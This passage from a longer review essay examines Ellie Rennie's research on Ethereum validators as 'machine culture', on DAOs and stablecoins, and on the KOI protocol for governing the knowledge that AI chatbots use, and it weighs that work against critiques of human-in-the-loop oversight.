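Ethereum also has a rule for when many validators are absent. A block becomes final only when validators with two-thirds of the total stake agree on the state of the chain at regular checkpoints. If validators with more than a third of the stake are offline or fail to vote correctly, the network can enter an emergency state called the "inactivity leak", as it briefly did in May 2023. It then reduces the stakes of the inactive validators until the active ones control two-thirds of what remains.

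Suppose 100 validators hold 32 ETH each, or 3,200 ETH in total, and 40 go offline. The other 60 hold 1,920 ETH, which is 60% of the total and less than the two-thirds needed to finalise blocks. They can finalise blocks again once the total falls to 2,880 ETH. Ignoring other penalties, the offline validators' combined stake must therefore fall from 1,280 to 960 ETH, so each loses 8 ETH, a quarter of its deposit. If only 33 had gone offline, the rest would have held 67% and could have kept finalising blocks.

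Rennie infers from these rules that validators form a deme, or "we"-group, a concept she had earlier used to explain why outstations stayed offline. In this theory, culture comes before politics and economics. Validators share an inheritance, the current state of every account and smart contract. They continually sort good members from bad and together produce common knowledge, a version of the ledger that everyone accepts. Rennie calls this "machine culture".

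Groups form around Ethereum, such as the researchers who debate changes to its protocol, and they have their own rituals. In the 2023 "KZG Ceremony", 141,416 participants each contributed part of a shared secret to a set-up that Ethereum needed to run faster and charge lower fees. The result was secure as long as at least one participant was honest and did not publish their part.

The last step of the argument is about the danger of drawing Ethereum into outside politics. Developers want to use validators for more than keeping Ethereum's own record, and Rennie illustrates the risk with a hypothetical from a 2023 blog post by Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder. In it, a stablecoin relies on exchange rates that validators vote on every hour, losing money if they stray from the median vote. The system works well and expands to more currencies. In 2034 a political crisis leaves Brazil with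 two rival digital currencies, BRL-N (North) and BRL-S (South), each with supporters at home and abroad. Ethereum's community cannot agree on which rate to support. One camp proposes a fork, a change to the software that would isolate validators who back the "incorrect" rate, and Ethereum splits into two blockchains.

Rennie describes a similar real case, in which Myanmar's government in exile defied the military regime by creating its own digital currency on another blockchain, Stellar, though it did not ask validators to set the price. She concludes that people may one day have to protect machine culture from human politics, perhaps with something like a UNESCO convention.

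### Culture or incentives

Economists and engineers usually explain Ethereum's security without reference to culture. They attribute it to mechanism design, which means writing rules that lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants. In this view, validators are honest because they earn more that way, and an attacker would have to buy too much stake for the attack to be worthwhile. The rewards, the penalties and the inactivity leak all fit this explanation at least as well as they fit Rennie's. The leak, for example, applies regardless of motive, so a validator that is offline because of a power cut loses as much as one that is staging a boycott.

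Rennie replies that developers of competing blockchains have found that a good mechanism can still fail to produce a lasting chain. She gives no examples, and a chain with sound rules may fail because too few people use it. A proper test would compare blockchains with similar rules and different communities, but her essay is only about Ethereum.

Culture explains more when the rules can't decide a question. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum. The community disagreed about whether to reverse the theft, and the two sides became Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. Incentives inside the software could not settle this, because the dispute was about which software to run. Similarly, in Buterin's Brazil example, his voting rule rewards whoever sides with the majority but doesn't help people decide which currency is the real one. People settle such questions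 by their shared ideas of what Ethereum is for, which can fairly be called culture.

But these ideas belong to the people who operate the validators. A validator runs whatever software its operator installs. Unlike the families on an outstation, it does not learn from its neighbours what is worth having. "Machine culture" is probably best read as a metaphor for the operators' habits and loyalties.

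Her practical warning does not depend on the metaphor, since Buterin reaches much the same conclusion without any theory of demes. He argues that the more questions about the outside world validators have to answer, the more outside disputes will divide them. His story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely a split is, but he based it on events that had happened in several large countries within a decade.

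### DAOs and stablecoins

Rennie also took part in a much broader survey of research on DAOs, *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024), which sets out questions for computer science, economics, ethics, law, organisational science and political science. According to the survey, over 13,000 DAOs in 2022 had 1.6 million participants and controlled $16 billion. Many of the questions came from practitioners, some at workshops like the one Rennie helped run at Devcon. She is the seventh of 29 authors and did not contribute to the computer science chapter, so the survey's proposals cannot be credited to her.

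Tan and colleagues make two points that bear on her method. They think a study of how DAO culture evolves would need much more data from outside the blockchain, which the Observatory was meant to collect. They also want DAOs to have more privacy. ConstitutionDAO, which raised money to bid for a copy of the US Constitution, went into the auction at a disadvantage because everyone could see how much it had. Private treasuries and votes would help such groups, but would hide some of what researchers can now read on the chain.

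More recently, she has been studying stablecoins with ethnographic methods, according to RMIT University, which gives no findings. According to Ahmed and Aldasoro's *Foreign demand for stablecoins and the US dollar* (2026), the stablecoin market is worth around $300 billion, almost all of it in dollar tokens, and people outside the United States hold two-thirds to three-quarters of those tokens. Liang and Neiman report in *Stablecoins After GENIUS* (2026) that foreign authorities worry this will weaken their control over monetary policy.

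National politics can therefore affect Ethereum through the tokens on it, even if validators never vote on an exchange rate. If Ethereum split as in Buterin's story, every dollar-backed token would exist on both chains, but its issuer would have reserves for only one copy and would have to choose which to honour. A few companies might then decide which chain survived, whatever the validators preferred.

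## Governing the knowledge that AI systems use

Rennie came to AI partly through a problem with Telescope. When she used the bot to study SourceCred, the messages it collected were often hard to interpret without knowing the events around them. Her team therefore connected Telescope to a knowledge-sharing protocol, KOI (Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure), so that researchers could attach notes and links to each message. BlockScience had designed KOI to organise its own records, which a chatbot could then search.

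In *Building the Loop*, Rennie, Nabben and colleagues (2026) describe the combined system and use it to argue for a different way of overseeing AI. The paper comes from the ADM+S project that Rennie leads with Potts, in which BlockScience and Metagov are partners. Its seven authors include BlockScience founder Michael Zargham and Luke Miller, who develops both KOI and Telescope, so the paper is an account by people who built and use the system.

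### Artificial organisational intelligence

The paper's central idea is "artificial organisational intelligence", the capacity of an organisation to make its knowledge legible, so that people and software can find and read it, and governable, so that the organisation can decide who uses it and for what. This knowledge includes routines, rules and unwritten know-how as well as documents. An outsider could then use AI to question the organisation itself instead of one of its representatives, and organisations could question one another the same way. Rennie and colleagues describe this as a state that organisations have yet to reach.

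They do not propose to replace organisations with AI, since people would still do the work and make the rules. Artificial organisational intelligence would include information that a chatbot added to a folder of files may lack. Such a chatbot can find a company's travel policy. But unless someone has recorded the information, it cannot provide the fact that the finance team stopped applying one clause last year, that only managers may see the appendix, or who must agree before the policy changes.

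The idea draws on economic theories of why firms exist. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that managing people inside a firm can cost less than finding, bargaining with and policing outside suppliers. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later described a firm as a collection of routines, many barely documented, that preserve its know-how. Rennie and colleagues think KOI could make coordination between organisations cheaper, so that small ones could work together without merging or putting everything into one database. According to ADM+S, the project's larger aim is an "AI theory of the firm".

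Unwritten know-how is the hardest part of this plan. Rennie and colleagues cite Julian Orr's study of Xerox repair technicians, who kept important diagnostic knowledge in the stories they told one another rather than in the company's databases. Someone could record the stories, but a technician also knows which one fits the machine in front of them. It is unclear how much of an organisation's knowledge can be captured in writing, and the amount probably varies a lot between kinds of work.

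### How KOI works

KOI connects systems that an organisation already uses, such as chat services, shared drives and note-taking programs. It works in five steps:

1. Each document, message or other item has a reference identifier, much like a library call number. Anyone who has the identifier can ask for the item, but the identifier does not reveal what the item contains.
2. Each group runs one or more nodes, programs that keep track of the identifiers and apply the group's own rules about sharing.
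3. When an item appears, changes or is no longer available, the node sends a signal to the nodes that subscribe to it: "new", "update" or "forget".
4. A node that receives a signal can request the item. The node that holds it may supply or refuse it, depending on who is asking.
5. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, answers questions from the items it may see, under the group's instructions about how to use them.

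In BlockScience's *KOI-net Protocol Specification Draft v1.0*, a node that has an item's identifier can ask for a "manifest" before requesting the full item. The manifest gives the item's date and a short code computed from its contents. If the code has changed, so have the contents, and the node can decide whether it wants the new version. Nodes also sign their messages cryptographically, so the recipient can verify which node sent them. The protocol covers only the messages between nodes, and each group decides what happens inside its own nodes.

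Suppose a tenants' union and a legal centre each run a node and keep their own filing systems. The union writes a report on evictions, and its node sends the centre a "new" signal with the report's identifier. The centre requests the report and receives it, but the union's node refuses a request from a landlords' association that has the same identifier. When the union corrects a figure, its node sends an "update" signal, and the centre's chatbot can answer from the corrected report.

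The group can limit the model more reliably by withholding a document than by telling the model how to use it. The model cannot read a document that a node withholds, but once it has the document, it may not follow the group's instructions.

Rennie and colleagues acknowledge another limit in a footnote. Metagov's early version connected KOI to ChatGPT, so its answers still reflected OpenAI's training and rules. They point out that a group can use any model with KOI, including one of its own. But training a model from scratch is too expensive for most small organisations, so they will usually depend on choices made by another developer.

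### The withdrawn message

In one case described in the paper, a Metagov contributor let the researchers use a post from the organisation's Slack, a workplace chat service, but soon had second thoughts. The contributor went back to the private message in which Telescope had asked for consent and chose "Revoke". This triggered a deletion signal containing the post's identifier, and a plugin removed the post from the researcher's files in Obsidian, a note-taking program.

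The post stayed in Metagov's Slack, where the contributor had meant it as part of a discussion. Its identifier stayed in the system, which preserved the context around the missing post. KOI also kept a record of the deletion, but not the deleted text, so that people could later check that the permission had changed.

The contributor could therefore withdraw a single message from the research while leaving it available to colleagues. This is more flexible than the Crypto-Governance Observatory's own server, where withdrawal has a time limit. The case also interested the researchers because the consent rule came from outside Metagov. A university ethics committee required it, and the software applied it inside another organisation's systems.

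Rennie and colleagues write that the infrastructure "enforces those decisions in real time". It did so for the researcher's files because the team had set up the plugin to delete whatever a contributor withdrew. Not every KOI network works this way, because BlockScience describes the signals as "messages, not operations" and leaves each node free to decide how to react. Another organisation that had already copied the post could therefore keep it. The signal also would not remove a paraphrase from someone's field notes or retract an answer that a chatbot had already based on the post. In a small group, a record of the deletion may be enough for people to guess whose message it was.

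Groups that want withdrawal to work across a network would therefore have to agree to honour "forget" signals, and would need a way to check that the others had complied.

### Who builds the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who oversees an automated system, often by approving its decisions. Policymakers often require one. Rennie and colleagues take their criticism of this approach from the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein, whose 2024 paper "Lost in the Loop" became a chapter in *Global Governance by Data* (2026). Goldenfein argued that the human decision-maker often serves as a conceptual shortcut in law, because identifying a person with authority avoids harder questions about how people take part in the system and who is responsible for the rest of it. Goldenfein wanted to trace responsibility to those with the authority to specify automated systems, including the companies that advise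 on, design and build the software.

Rennie and colleagues argue that oversight of AI in organisations depends less on a person checking each decision than on who sets the system's permissions and gives it context. For example, if a council's chatbot uses an outdated rulebook to answer questions about benefits, an employee who checks every answer against the same rulebook will approve the mistakes. The people who chose the rulebook, or failed to replace it, have more influence over the answers than the employee does.

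In Rennie and colleagues' own project, ethnographers help build the knowledge that AI systems use. They label messages, link them to other material and decide whether a colleague, the whole community or a language model may read a note. The team calls this role a "context-librarian". An organisation could then query the notes through a chatbot, or an AI agent could receive them continuously and use them in budget decisions. That makes the researcher partly responsible for the system's answers. It also raises a problem of consent, because someone who lets an ethnographer quote a message may not expect it to affect the organisation's spending.

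The evidence against human checks is less settled than *Building the Loop* suggests. Rennie and colleagues write that human oversight rarely corrects algorithmic bias. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) agrees that studies consistently find oversight does not improve system performance, but objects that researchers generalise from highly stylised experiments. He

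distinguishes laws that treat the person as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as one input in a supply chain, because each gives the person a different amount of control and blame. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) also find that safety and legal compliance vary greatly with how the person is involved, from trivial monitoring to close involvement throughout.

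The criticism is therefore most convincing where a person approves results without the time, information or power to change them. A model can misread even well-chosen sources. An organisation that lets AI make payments would still want someone who can stop a bad one, although a well-built loop makes that person's job easier.

BMann Consulting's *Knowledge Networks and the Politics of Protocols*, a response to BlockScience's plans for KOI, compares those plans to ordinary open-source development, where it argues that decisions often depend on who can pay for the work. A protocol that lets every group set its own rules will be most useful to groups with programmers.

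Rennie and colleagues say that their approach does not answer questions of liability or regulation. If the legal centre's chatbot gave a tenant wrong advice based on the union's report, KOI might help show which version of the report the chatbot had used, but it would not determine whether the centre, the union or the model's maker had to pay. Rennie and colleagues suggest that rules within organisations, including rules that several organisations share, could help reduce harm from AI. Rennie's published views on AI concern this kind of governance.

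### BlockScience and Metagov

The most detailed evidence comes from Kelsie Nabben, a co-author of *Building the Loop*, who had earlier studied BlockScience while also doing contract work there. The company had put its records into a searchable database. In *AI as a constituted system*, Nabben recounts telling the project's leader that she did not use it because she would rather ask a colleague who was likely to know. She suggested a chat interface instead. Two days later the team had added a chatbot, KMS-GPT, to the company's Slack, though it could not yet answer questions. Once it could, it ran on OpenAI's model and looked up passages in BlockScience's records before answering.

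Much of the work of governing KMS-GPT concerned those records. The chief operating officer asked what the team had fed into the bot, in case the company was breaking confidentiality agreements. The team had used only non-confidential material, including published papers, shareable meeting recordings and chat channels open to all staff. Operations staff drafted a policy on the use of language models, with some help from ChatGPT, and the developers made the bot list its sources. They also found that it was reading its own answers in Slack and repeating them. One remedy they discussed was letting staff mark answers with coloured symbols, so the bot would be less likely to draw on the bad ones.

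These episodes support the argument that people govern such a system largely by choosing its sources and rules. But the staff still needed a person to be accountable for it. Managers who wanted to know why the bot had behaved as it did often asked the project's leader, on whose laptop it ran at first. Nabben attributes part of the experiment's success to BlockScience being a small private company with clear aims and authority, and expects the same work to be much harder across several organisations. KOI is for networks of organisations, so her study of one company covers the easier case.

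Metagov is a harder case because its members work across many platforms and it has less hierarchy. At a seminar in August 2024, Coco, Miller and colleagues invited members to discuss which messages the KOI system could see and how to opt in or out (*Introducing KOI*, 2024). Brooke Ann Coco, a doctoral student whom Rennie supervises, has since studied how Metagov looks after its shared knowledge. In *Knowledge Organization as Governance* (2025), she warns that groups that grow without clear boundaries, leadership or vision can let their common resources decay.

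Coco's example is Govbase, an earlier data project that outgrew its technology and became a "data swamp", according to Bruns's (2025) notes on her talk, in *Developing a Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure*. This happened partly because nobody had the dedicated job of looking after the data and people could not use it in their daily work. Metagov's KOI group has therefore been developing guidelines for a data commons.

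Govbase is a good argument for governing knowledge before connecting AI to it, but it also shows that KOI leaves people a lot of work, because they have to label the material, correct it and keep the permissions up to date. Ethnographers did part of this work at Metagov with research funding, which most volunteer groups do not have.

*Building the Loop* describes a set of tools and one case in which consent was withdrawn. It does not measure whether an organisation using KOI gets more accurate answers, saves time or leaks less information than one using an ordinary chatbot. ADM+S lists comparing standard and customised AI tools, including their efficiency and accuracy, as one of the project's objectives. Development of *KOI-net*, the software for building nodes, has continued, and it reached version 2.1.2 in August 2026.
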